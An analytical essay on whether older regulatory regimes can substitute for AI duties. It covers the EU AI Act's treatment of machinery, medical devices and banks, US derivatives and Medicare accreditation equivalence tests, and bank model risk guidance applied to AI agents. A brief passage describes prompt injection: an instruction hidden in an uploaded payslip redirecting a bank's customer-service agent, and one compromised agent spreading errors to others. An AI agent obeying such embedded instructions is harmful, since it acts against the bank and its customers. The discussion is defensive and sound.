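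4. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker may follow the Act's standards instead. Doing so creates a presumption that the machine meets the machinery regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.
5. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

The trade union officials Ståhl and Romani call the period until then a limbo. The description is fair, but the move did not cause the limbo. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties of lift and toy makers to 2 August 2028, even though their products stayed in Section A. General machinery safety rules apply throughout, so a brake that cannot detect pedestrians may well be unlawful already.

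The move could create a gap on 2 August 2028. On that day the Act's duties start automatically for a lift maker, but equivalent duties start for a forklift maker only if the Commission has finished its delegated acts and neither Parliament nor the Council has objected. The legislators wrote in recital 42 that they wanted "to avoid a legal gap", and they gave the Commission a deadline, but that deadline places no duties on manufacturers. The article that arranges the transfer has no fallback if the Commission misses the deadline, and the EU has already postponed the high-risk duties once.

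The interim standards would not fill that gap, because a maker that ignores them breaches no AI requirement until the Commission writes one. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

Another gap could remain even if the Commission finishes on time. The delegated acts have to reflect the duties of makers, but not Article 26, which deals with the organisations that use high-risk AI. In this case that is the warehouse. Under Article 26, the employer would have had to:

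- tell workers and their representatives before introducing the system
- assign competent people to oversee it
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- suspend use if it had reason to think the system presented a risk.

Article 26 no longer applies to the forklift, and nothing in the transfer replaces it, though the employer still has obligations under general workplace safety law. The delegated acts should require the maker to build a brake that can record events, but they need not require the warehouse to keep the recording, which is the record missing in Ståhl and Romani's example.

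Ståhl and Romani also warn against further narrowing the definition of a safety component. The amendment excluded systems used solely for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The current definition still covers AI-supported emergency braking, both because of its purpose and because of the effect of its failure.

### The 2026 negotiation

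On 26 March 2026, Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have moved all twelve laws in Section A, including the machinery law, to Section B. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese institute IPN, explains that amendment 44 would have made this change by abolishing Section A. Device law would then have become the main route for approving the scan reader, and few of the Act's provisions would have applied directly.

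The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements for medical devices. Negotiators failed to reach a deal on 28 April but succeeded overnight on 6–7 May. The deal moved only machinery out of Section A and allowed duties for the remaining Section A products to be limited under Article 2(13). The European Parliament (2026) replaced its March amendments with the agreed text on 16 June. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The rise in abstentions is hard to interpret because the same vote covered postponed deadlines and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent.

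The device makers did not get the outcome they wanted. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), their trade association, MedTech Europe, argues that the device regulations already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. It says that adding the AI Act does not raise these standards, and that the extra administration could delay patients' access to new technology. It also asks for the Act's high-risk requirements to be implemented through device law.

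These are two different arguments. If device law already does everything the Act does, nobody needs to implement the Act's requirements through it. If something is missing, MedTech Europe is objecting to a second set of procedures and proposing to add the missing requirements to device law. The second argument is easier to defend, and machinery makers got roughly that arrangement. The first is a claim of equivalence, which the Commission now has to examine duty by duty under Article 2(13). MedTech Europe's later statement, *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes that article as only a potential mechanism.

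MedTech Europe attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. In recital 42, the legislators cite the specific nature of the sector, a possible overlap between the machinery regulation and the AI Act, and a need for simpler rules for AI-enabled machines.

But much the same could be said of lifts, pressure equipment and scan readers. The recital does not explain why machinery should be freed from the Act's direct duties while those products remain subject to them, and it cites no evidence that machinery law is better at catching AI failures. It also says that the machinery regulation needs new requirements to match the Act's protection. The decision therefore looks more like a political settlement than the result of an equivalence test. The unions' objection is strongest here, because the legislators removed the direct duties and left the replacement to be written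 later.

### Medical devices may follow

The Commission was preparing another proposal that could reverse the outcome for devices. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025) states that the health commissioner planned to propose revised device rules at the end of that year. The resulting proposal, in December 2025, would move both medical device regulations to Section B. Only a month earlier, according to MedTech Europe, the Commission had reaffirmed that the AI Act should apply across sectors.

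MedTech Europe said in June 2026 that it would keep pressing its case in the revision, which was still in progress. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that regulatory specialists speaking at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products.

If the move goes through, Article 2(13) will no longer apply to scan readers, because it covers only Section A. Patients' protection will depend on the terms of the move. Legislators could require device law to reflect the Act's requirements by a fixed date, as they did for machinery, or merely ask rulemakers to take those requirements into account, as they did for cars. Unless legislators add a clause to preserve them, a hospital would also lose its Article 26 obligations for the scan reader, just as the warehouse did for the forklift.

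### Banks and insurers

Annex I does not include banking law, but the Act counts a bank's compliance with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law towards its own requirements. Those rules cover how a bank organises, controls and supervises its business. How much this compliance counts depends on whether the bank built or bought its credit model.

A bank that builds a model for its own use is the model's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it into service. A provider must have a quality management system with thirteen elements. Article 17(4) treats ten of them as fulfilled if the bank complies with the governance rules in EU banking law. The ten include design control, testing and validation, data management, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers.

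Complying with banking law does not satisfy the other three requirements, in points (g), (h) and (i) of Article 17(1), which cover the risk management system, monitoring after the AI system goes into use, and procedures for reporting serious incidents. These exclusions make sense. Risk management under the Act, for example, has to consider harm to the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people the model assesses, which a bank's own risk process may not.

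A bank that buys its model is normally a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system. Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, and Article 26(5) treats a bank as meeting this duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. The same paragraph requires deployers to suspend use of a system that may present a risk and to report serious incidents. The better reading is that a bank must still do both, because complying with the governance rules fulfils only "the monitoring obligation". A bank could argue otherwise, because the subparagraph cited for that obligation contains all these duties.

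The result is slightly odd, because a bank that builds its model must run the Act's own monitoring system, while a bank that buys the same model can rely on banking law's governance rules. The supplier must monitor too, but it depends on the bank for much of its information. If the model becomes less accurate because local borrowers have changed, the bank's repayment records will show it first.

Both clauses require the bank to comply with the governance rules, which is stricter than Colorado's "subject to" wording for insurers. A country's financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act against banks, so it can judge compliance with both sets of rules. This should avoid Colorado's potential conflict between an attorney general and an insurance commissioner, but it also makes a second authority less likely to notice if the supervisor is lax about governance.

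The Act's other technical requirements still apply to the credit model, including checks for bias in the data, human oversight and accuracy. Banks can keep the Act's documents and logs with the records they must already hold under financial law. Before using a credit model, a lender must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, and the 2026 amendment lets the lender reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The same rules apply to the AI that insurers use to price life and health cover.

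In 2025 the European Banking Authority, which develops common rules for banks and their supervisors, mapped the Act against existing rules for banks and payment firms and wrote to the Commission, according to *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The authority found no significant contradictions, considered the two regimes complementary and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

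The lack of contradictions should reassure a bank worried about conflicting requirements, but it does not establish that banking law protects borrowers as well as the Act does. Two laws can be consistent because they cover different things, and calling them complementary suggests that each adds something the other lacks.

The authority also compared only the rules and did not check how banks apply them. Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, found only a few firms effectively applying data management standards and adjusting them to AI models. Data management is one of the ten elements that Article 17(4) credits, so a bank that satisfies general governance rules might receive credit without having adapted its data controls to AI. Article 10 reduces this problem because it separately requires the bank to examine the model's data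 for bias, and Article 17(4) does not exempt the bank from that requirement.

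## How to test whether an older regime is equivalent

A legislature that accepts an older regime in place of a new duty assumes that the older regime protects people about as well. Under Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the European Commission will have to test that assumption for AI in products. Colorado's repealed bank clause left the test to the attorney general and the courts. Neither law sets out a method, but two American systems outside AI have had to develop one. Derivatives regulators compare foreign rules with their own. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, has sent government inspectors back into hospitals to see what private inspectors missed.

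### Comparing rules with rules

An assessor can compare two regimes line by line, looking in the older rulebook for a counterpart to each requirement in the newer one, or compare outcomes to see whether both achieve the same result by different means. Suppose one country requires a dealer to confirm a trade in writing within one day and another allows two. The rules differ line by line, but their outcomes may be the same if either deadline gives both parties a reliable record before a dispute is likely. Comparing outcomes avoids rejecting a good regime over a harmless difference, but it gives the assessor more room to accept a weak one.

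American derivatives regulators combine the two. In 2013 the CFTC made separate findings for different groups of duties. Its finding on European trading rules, for example, covered four CFTC requirements for dealers: written agreements with trading partners, regular checks that both sides' records of their trades match, confirmation of each trade, and daily trading records. The CFTC gave only the EU and Japan credit for rules of this kind, according to its *Release Number 6802-13* (2013).

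The CFTC put off deciding whether foreign rules on reporting trades were equivalent to its own. According to the law firm Orrick, its staff said instead that they would not recommend action against certain dealers in the EU and four other jurisdictions for failing to report some trades with foreign counterparties. That relief expired on fixed dates in 2014, or earlier if the CFTC decided on equivalence. A European dealer could therefore follow European law in keeping its record of a trade, while its duty to report the same trade was only suspended.

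The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates derivatives based on securities, requires foreign rules to produce regulatory outcomes comparable to those of American law. When UBS and Credit Suisse asked the SEC to accept compliance with Swiss rules on risk control, internal supervision, record keeping and reporting, their application compared the two sets of rules (SEC, 2021). So the evidence about outcomes was a comparison of the rules' texts, and the applicants wrote it. The SEC published a proposed order for comment before deciding.

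The SEC also set conditions that limited the credit to matters on which it considered the outcomes comparable. Some conditions still require substantial work from firms. FindKnowDo's *SEC Specifies Financial Reporting Conditions for Non-U.S. SBSDs* describes one that requires foreign dealers without a bank regulator to send the SEC a financial report within 35 days of the end of every month.

Matching rules are of limited use if nobody enforces them. Britain's application to the SEC therefore included information on how British authorities supervise firms and enforce the rules. According to Patel's *SEC Grants Substituted Compliance Determination for France*, the SEC made an arrangement with two French authorities on supervision and enforcement. The CFTC had been less careful in 2013. In a statement attached to its *Comparability Determination for the European Union*, one commissioner objected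 that the agency had not completed its supervisory agreements with foreign regulators. The commissioner had wanted to review those agreements alongside the findings on the rules.

Even the SEC's test concerns the outcomes that rules and supervision are supposed to produce. A regulator could find the Swiss and American regimes comparable without ever counting how often dealers in each country actually lose their records.

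### Re-inspecting hospitals

Medicare did that kind of counting. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can let a state agency inspect it, or it can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats it as meeting the conditions. In the 2021 fiscal year, 82 per cent of participating hospitals used an accreditor, in most cases the Joint Commission.

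CMS approves an accreditor only if its standards meet or exceed Medicare's. Accreditors submit a table that compares their standards with each federal condition line by line. CMS also reviews their inspection procedures, training and finances.

CMS then had state inspectors, who did not know what the accreditor had found, revisit a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection to check the results. It used these visits to calculate a disparity rate, the share of re-inspected hospitals where the accreditor had missed a serious deficiency that the state inspectors found.

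Suppose state inspectors revisit 20 hospitals and find serious deficiencies at 10. If the accreditor had missed at least one of these deficiencies at eight of the 10, the disparity rate is 8 divided by 20, or 40 per cent.

The actual rates were about as bad. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) gives a rate of 42 per cent (42 of 99 hospitals) for the 2019 fiscal year and 45 per cent (18 of 40) for 2020. The pandemic stopped those visits in March 2020, and there were none in 2021. CMS says the rates for most types of facility have been above an acceptable level since 2000.

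The disparity rate's denominator includes hospitals where there was nothing serious to miss. In 2019 state inspectors found serious deficiencies at only 48 of the 99 hospitals, and accreditors had missed something at 42 of those 48, or seven in eight. Accreditors did no better with home health agencies, missing something at seven of the eight where state inspectors found serious deficiencies. The agencies' disparity rate was much lower that year, at 8 per cent, because those eight were among 84 agencies that the inspectors revisited.

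The rate can overstate accreditors' failures in other ways. An accreditor that records four of five serious problems at a hospital is scored the same as one that records none. Conditions can also change in the weeks between the two visits. The rate also assumes that the state's findings are correct, since it leaves out serious problems that only the accreditor found. Two state teams visiting the same hospital a month apart would presumably disagree sometimes too, and without knowing how often, it is hard to say how much of the 42 per cent reflects poor work by accreditors. Small samples add noise as well, and the 2020 rate of 100 per cent for psychiatric hospitals was based on five visits.

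Even with these allowances, the figures are strong evidence against relying on comparing written standards alone. CMS had already found the accreditors' standards at least as strict as its own, yet the accreditors missed serious problems at most of the hospitals where state inspectors found them.

### What CMS did about it

When state inspectors found a serious deficiency, CMS withdrew the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until it complied. CMS also held regular calls with the accreditors, shared its analyses with them and took part in training. In its report to Congress, CMS describes the rates as virtually stagnant over several years despite such efforts.

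In 2018 CMS also began a trial of sending observers on accreditors' inspections. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, CMS's final rule published in June 2026, describes what they saw in the first 30 visits. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some worked through yes-or-no checklists, and inspectors sometimes accepted a spoken assurance as proof of compliance. These observations help explain why accreditors missed problems that re-inspections had found.

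In 2024 CMS proposed using both re-inspection and observation. The final rule keeps only observation and abolishes the disparity rate from June 2027. Most commenters wanted re-inspections phased out or abandoned. They argued that a second full inspection within 60 days burdened hospitals, and that comparing inspections made on different dates was an unfair way to judge an accreditor. CMS agreed, and also considers observation more accurate.

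The replacement is a process disparity rate. If an accreditor should have checked 100 conditions and observers saw it check 75, the rate is 25 per cent. This measures whether inspectors check what they should, but they can check all 100 conditions and still miss a blocked fire exit. They may also work more carefully when observed. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed visits, but reports that its pilot found no sign of this. It wants future visits to be unannounced, but admits that scheduling problems may require some flexibility.

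CMS has reason to be wary of process measures. From 2017 to 2019, accreditors averaged between 85 and 99 per cent on tasks such as sending complete letters and keeping a database accurate. CMS later dropped those measures because they were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance. Observing an inspection is a much closer check on that judgement than marking letters. Still, CMS is giving up its only routine count of what inspectors miss at accredited hospitals, and the case for keeping some re-inspections, though fewer than before, seems strong.

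The 2026 rule also addresses causes by requiring accreditors to adopt the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard, train their inspectors with CMS's courses, and publish a plan of correction if they perform poorly. It limits the consulting they can sell to the hospitals they inspect. In a memo to state inspectors, CMS (2026) adds that some accreditors had let facilities choose periods when they would not be inspected, and that some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them.

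### What patient outcomes can add

A disparity rate measures missed deficiencies, which may or may not hurt anyone. Many of these deficiencies concerned fire safety, such as problems with sprinklers and smoke barriers, which would not lower a hospital's survival rate unless there was a fire.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, found 24 studies of accreditation and patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported none, and no study found a negative effect overall. The favourable results on deaths came from only two accreditation schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one.

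This is encouraging for accreditation, but much of it doesn't address Medicare's question. Several of the mortality studies compared hospitals that complied well and badly with an accreditor's standards. That comparison can suggest that the standards are worth following, but it cannot establish that the accreditor's inspections are as good as the state's. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 24 outcome measures at 1,043 large hospitals under two different accreditors, so it also leaves out hospitals that the state inspects.

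The most relevant comparison is between accredited and state-inspected hospitals treating similar patients. Even then, hospitals choose their route, and those that pay for accreditation may be larger or richer. A difference in death rates could come from the staff or the patients rather than the inspector. A small difference could also hide a serious failure that affects few people.

An independent team could re-test a sample of banks' AI lending models that examiners had already passed, and count how many had a serious bias the examiners missed. Researchers could also compare how often banks under different regimes refuse older applicants. They would learn more about the harm this way than by re-testing, but less about the examiners, and differences in who applies to each bank would make the results harder to interpret.

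### Four questions

Derivatives and hospitals suggest four questions to ask about an older regime before accepting it in place of an AI duty:

1. Does it address the same harm?
2. Does it demand evidence that would reveal that harm?
3. Is someone able to enforce it?
4. Will it stay in force unchanged?

Suppose a bank must test its models every year for bias against older people and correct any it finds. It uses one model to approve loans and another to screen job applicants. For the lending model, the older regime is supervisory guidance that banks should validate their models' accuracy. For the hiring model, it is a law that bans age discrimination and lets rejected applicants complain. These descriptions are simplified, but each regime has strengths the other lacks.

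| Question | Validation guidance, for lending | Complaint-based law, for hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm? | Partly: its main concern is losses to the bank | Yes |
| Revealing evidence? | Only if the bank reports results by age | Not before somebody complains |
| Able to enforce? | Yes, through examiners who can see the model | Yes, but an applicant has to suspect discrimination |
| Unchanged? | Agencies can rewrite it without a vote | The legislature would have to amend it |

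Comparing the texts of two regimes is probably most likely to mislead on evidence. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants who would all repay, of whom 900 are under sixty and 100 are older. If it refuses 27 of the younger applicants (3 per cent) and 23 of the older ones (23 per cent), its overall error rate is 5 per cent. An examiner whose validation report gives only the overall rate would not learn that the model is nearly eight times as likely to refuse an older applicant who would repay. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because the bank does not see whether the people it refused would have repaid and has to estimate it.

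The hiring law fails on the same question for another reason. It bans exactly the harm the AI duty is meant to prevent, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot compare it with thousands of others. The employer could make that comparison but has no duty to.

An assessor should consider all the rules that apply to a model, because older regimes may together be equivalent to the AI duty even if none is alone. Banks, for example, are subject to discrimination law as well as validation guidance. But combining regimes only helps if the evidence collected under one bears on the harm that another prohibits. In the lending example it doesn't, because the validation report has no results by age for a discrimination lawyer to use. If the guidance required those results, the combination might well be good enough.

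The legislature could also give partial credit, as the CFTC did, by accepting the validation report but still requiring a yearly test by age. Firms would then have to follow parts of two regimes. In a dissent printed with the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013), a commissioner complained that the findings had done little to reduce firms' uncertainty and duplicate compliance.

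### When the older regime changes

An assessor can answer the first three questions correctly and still be wrong a few years later. Suppose a state credits banks for following federal guidance that calls for yearly model validation. Three years later, the federal agencies let each bank decide how often to validate, and one bank switches to every five years. It still follows the guidance, so it still complies with the state's AI law, but applicants have lost most of the protection. The risk is real, since American bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in 2026.

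The newer duty can also change. CMS revised some of its conditions for hospitals in May 2020 but did not ask accreditors to submit matching standards until the next fiscal year. In the meantime, hospitals could count as meeting conditions that their accreditor's standards did not yet reflect.

Crediting the older regime as it stood on a fixed date protects the state's law from later weakening, but it doesn't preserve the federal supervision that made the regime worth crediting. If the guidance were withdrawn, banks would still have to follow it, but federal examiners would no longer check whether they did.

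Another is to make the credit expire on a set date unless an authority renews it. CMS can approve an accreditor for no more than six years, and in 2020 it gave the Joint Commission's hospital programme only two. Until 2010 that programme had a special status in statute and needed no approval from CMS. Regular review is an improvement, but it takes staff and time. CMS has 210 days to decide on a complete application. The CFTC was still receiving applications in 2021, when Britain and the EU asked it to credit their capital rules for dealers.

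Deadlines can also produce hurried decisions. According to the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Switzerland* (2013), foreign dealers' temporary relief from the CFTC's firm-wide rules was due to end by 21 December 2013. The CFTC issued its findings that month, while its supervisory agreements were still unfinished. An authority that runs out of time has to conduct a weak review, grant an extension without a review, or suddenly impose the new duty on firms that had relied on the credit.

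A legislature can instead make the credit conditional on what the older regime contains. For the bias duty, the statute could credit federal guidance only while that guidance requires yearly tests with results broken down by age. If the agencies dropped that requirement, the credit would end without waiting for a review date. This protects applicants best, but a bank could fall out of compliance because of a change it had no part in and may not have noticed. Conditions written too tightly would also end the credit when a federal agency improved its guidance, for example by replacing a yearly test with continuous monitoring.

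An authority with the power to withdraw credit can use more judgement, ignoring harmless changes and acting on serious ones. But somebody has to follow the older regime closely enough to notice the serious changes, and withdrawal has to be practical. CMS can easily return one hospital to state inspection, but withdrawing approval from the Joint Commission would be harder because state agencies would have about 2,900 more hospitals to inspect. Accreditors together survey more than 9,000 providers a year, according to CMS (2026). The number of facilities relying on accreditation grew by 11 per cent between 2019 and 2021, even though CMS considered the disparity rates unacceptable.

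An AI authority could get into the same position if it accepts bank supervision as adequate and never hires anyone who can examine a lending model. It would have the legal power to withdraw its acceptance but nobody to take over the work. Keeping a small team to re-test a sample of models would make withdrawal more credible and give the authority its own evidence of what the bank examiners miss. The team would duplicate some of the examiners' work, so the legislature would give up part of the saving that made deference attractive.

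## Bank model risk management and the AI systems it leaves out

A state that accepted bank supervision in place of its own AI duties would mostly be relying on a process that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly set out in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a much shorter text that keeps the main steps, so the 2011 version remains the fullest account of how a bank should treat a model.

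The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces model risk guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together in extreme markets, and had not subjected those models to enough independent challenge. The resulting process is good at checking whether a number is right, and it concentrates on numbers that could cost a bank money.

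### The process from 2011

Under the 2011 guidance, a model was a quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, so our lender's credit score qualifies. The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was quantitative.

The bank enters each model in an inventory, with its purpose, inputs, restrictions on use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned reviews. If the personnel department starts screening job applicants with the credit score, a good inventory should reveal that nobody approved this use. The guidance tied the amount of scrutiny to how much depends on a model. It set no fixed tiers, but banks commonly sort their models into tiers to decide how much scrutiny each one gets. A model that approves most of a bank's mortgages gets far more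 attention than one that forecasts how much cash a branch needs.

People who did not build the model then validate it. They first assess its conceptual soundness by asking why the developers chose these variables, whether the data resemble the bank's customers, and how the model behaves when the inputs change. If ten dollars of extra income raises an applicant's probability of default from 3 to 9 per cent, the model is probably unstable. Validators who find serious deficiencies should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight limits.

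Once the model is running, bank staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also track overrides, in which loan officers reverse the model's decision. If officers keep approving people the model rejected, and those borrowers repay, the model needs to be revised.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, so the bank expected about 40 defaults. If the defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 52. If 70 borrowers default, the bank has to find out why, and may have to recalibrate or rebuild the model.

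The 2011 text called this critical questioning "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has the wrong incentive, and one whose reports nobody reads has no influence. According to the Federal Reserve, one sign of influence is a record of models that the bank changed because of validation. Such a record is useful to an examiner because a bank can produce many validation reports without changing anything in response.

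Banks had to apply the same principles to models they bought. A vendor should explain the design, provide test results and disclose the model's limitations. Since vendors often keep their code secret, the bank may have to learn about the model by varying its inputs and comparing its results with another model's. The bank should also check the model's predictions against its own customers' repayments, and have a plan in case the vendor goes out of business.

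### A stability check on the credit score

Defaults can take two or three years to appear, so the 2011 guidance recommended early warning measures that begin soon after launch. It left the choice to banks. A common one is the population stability index, which compares the scores applicants get now with the scores they got when the bank built the model:

Index = sum over all score bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

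Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Suppose that 25 per cent of applicants originally had low scores, 50 per cent middling scores and 25 per cent high scores, and that this year the shares are 40, 45 and 15 per cent.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
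| High | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Total | | | | | 0.127 |

When a band shrinks, both the difference and the logarithm are negative, so their product is still positive and gains in one band cannot cancel losses in another. The total is about 0.13, which a common rule of thumb counts as a moderate shift (below 0.1 is stable, and above 0.25 is large). With 30 new applicants, a total of 0.13 could easily be due to chance, but with 30,000 it almost certainly reflects a real change.

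The index shows that applicants' scores have changed, but not why. A recession may have cut people's incomes, an advertising campaign may have attracted a different group, or a broken data feed may be recording some incomes as zero. All three deserve attention, and the bank can start investigating years before the first defaults. The index also does not show whether scores have improved or worsened. If the shares had moved to 15, 45 and 40 per cent, so that many more applicants had high scores, it would still be 0.13.

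It also misses any failure that doesn't change the distribution of scores. If interest rates rise and borrowers with middling scores begin to default twice as often as the model predicts, but new applicants look the same as the old ones, the index stays at zero. Outcomes analysis will reveal the problem, but only after the loans have gone bad.

Both checks can miss bias. If the model has underrated creditworthy sixty-year-olds since its launch, their low scores are already part of the expected shares, so they don't change the index. Outcomes analysis also misses the bias unless the bank breaks its results down by age, which is part of discrimination testing under separate laws.

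### The same steps on a customer-service agent

Suppose the bank also runs a customer-service agent on its website, using a language model rented from a vendor. The agent answers questions about loans, reads documents that customers upload, and can move a payment date or waive a late fee.

The inventory carries over best, because the bank can record that it has the agent, who is responsible for it and what it may do. The entry is harder to keep current than the credit model's, because the agent's behaviour can change with the vendor's model, the bank's written instructions, the documents it consults or the tools it can use. American Banker says an inventory should also include tools the bank never bought, such as browser extensions and employees' personal accounts. Deciding how much scrutiny the agent needs is also harder. A bank can measure a credit model's importance by the size of the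 loan portfolio it supports, but the agent has no portfolio, so the actions it can take are probably a better guide.

Validators will struggle to assess a language model's conceptual soundness. With a credit model, they can ask why existing debt predicts default and check the answer against decades of lending records. They have no comparable way to explain why a language model gave a particular reply, and the vendor may not disclose the model's training data.

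Validators also cannot vary the inputs systematically. They can test incomes from very low to very high, but customers can phrase a question in endless ways. If the bank tries 1,000 realistic conversations and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would be 3,000 serious errors a year if the bank handles a million conversations. This bound holds only if real customers behave like those in the test.

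The bank can use outcomes analysis to check whether the interest rate the agent quoted matched the customer's account and whether each fee waiver followed policy. Advice is harder to check, because a customer who postponed a payment on the agent's suggestion and later fell behind might have fallen behind anyway. The bank can ask employees to grade a sample of conversations, but they will sometimes disagree, and no later event will settle who was right.

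The bank could calculate a stability index for the topics customers ask about. The index would detect a rise in questions about fees from 25 to 40 per cent of the total, but it would not show whether the answers were correct. It would also miss a change in the agent's behaviour if customers kept asking the same questions. For example, the vendor might alter the language model without telling the bank, so that the agent began granting waivers it used to refuse. The bank's change log would not record the update either, because the bank had not made it. The bank could catch such a change by running a fixed set of test conversations every day. Its contract could also require the vendor to give notice of updates or keep an agreed version available.

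Hostile inputs are a bigger departure from validators' usual work, which is to check that data are accurate and complete and that a model copes with extreme values. A loan applicant who lies about their income only changes the number in the income field, but an instruction hidden in a payslip can change what the agent does. Testing more payslips from honest customers will not reveal this weakness. A security team has to look for it by deliberately attacking the agent, and has to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

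Finally, the agent takes actions itself, whereas a credit model produces an estimate and the bank decides what to do with it. The agent might conclude correctly that a fee was a mistake and then refund it twice, and a reviewer who read only the conversation would think it had gone well. The bank needs a record of the agent's actions, a cap on what it can refund without approval, and a way to reverse mistakes. The 2011 guidance recommended limits on the use of models, but limiting which loans a score may inform is simpler than limiting a sequence of actions.

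When agents work together, one agent's errors can spread because its output becomes another's input. American Banker cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87 per cent of later decisions within four hours. The mechanism is plausible, but American Banker does not describe the set-up, so the figure is weak evidence about any particular bank. A validator who approved each agent separately could miss how errors spread between them.

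### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined the Federal Reserve and the OCC in issuing the replacement guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance.

The footnote sorts systems by technology rather than by whether the old methods work on them. Suppose a language model reads a company's accounts and estimates its probability of default. The bank can compare those estimates with actual defaults, as it does for the credit score. This system clearly met the 2011 definition of a model, but it is apparently outside the scope of the new guidance because it is generative. It therefore loses a process that suited it fairly well. A chatbot that only writes text arguably never met the 2011 definition, which required a quantitative output, so excluding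 it mostly confirms a gap that already existed.

The credit score stays in scope, but under looser guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists the deletions, including detailed passages on overrides, early warning measures and the checking of computer code. The new guidance no longer calls for a review of each model at least once a year and lets the timing vary. It also puts less weight on separating validators from developers, so the quality of validation depends on the "rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

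A small change to the definition of model risk may matter more for borrowers. In 2011 the term meant the potential for "adverse consequences" from bad or misused models, such as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve now defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refused older applicants could still pose a risk under this definition if lawsuits or fines seemed likely, but the definition now covers the harm to the applicants less clearly.

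The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It is also relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking. Orrick says the earlier threshold was $1 billion, though the 2011 text does not give that figure.

Because departing from the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, the steps above are now advice, even for the credit score. The agencies were responding to complaints, reported by Orrick, that examiners were applying the old text more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks, where validating a simple model every year may cost more than the model's errors would. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker.

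### What still applies to the excluded systems

The model risk guidance does not cover a bank's AI agent, so the bank chooses its own controls. The agencies still supervise the bank's use of the agent and can act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. Separate guidance from 2023 covers the bank's relationship with its vendor. Consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws apply to the agent's actions as they would to an employee's.

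According to an earlier opinion piece in American Banker, from June 2026, regulators have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, but banks must face the risks regardless. That is surely right, but most of the laws an examiner could use are easiest to apply after an AI agent has harmed somebody. To intervene earlier, the examiner has to argue that the bank's controls are weak enough to be unsafe, without an agreed description of adequate controls to compare them with.

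The 2011 guidance had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because its definition of a model left out some qualitative methods. But it stated that banks should subject those methods to "a rigorous control process", whereas under the 2026 footnote the controls need only be "appropriate".

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed both this bulletin and the April one. The framework is a separate document, news release 2026-97a. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, which the OCC takes from a recent executive order, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and payment agents. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

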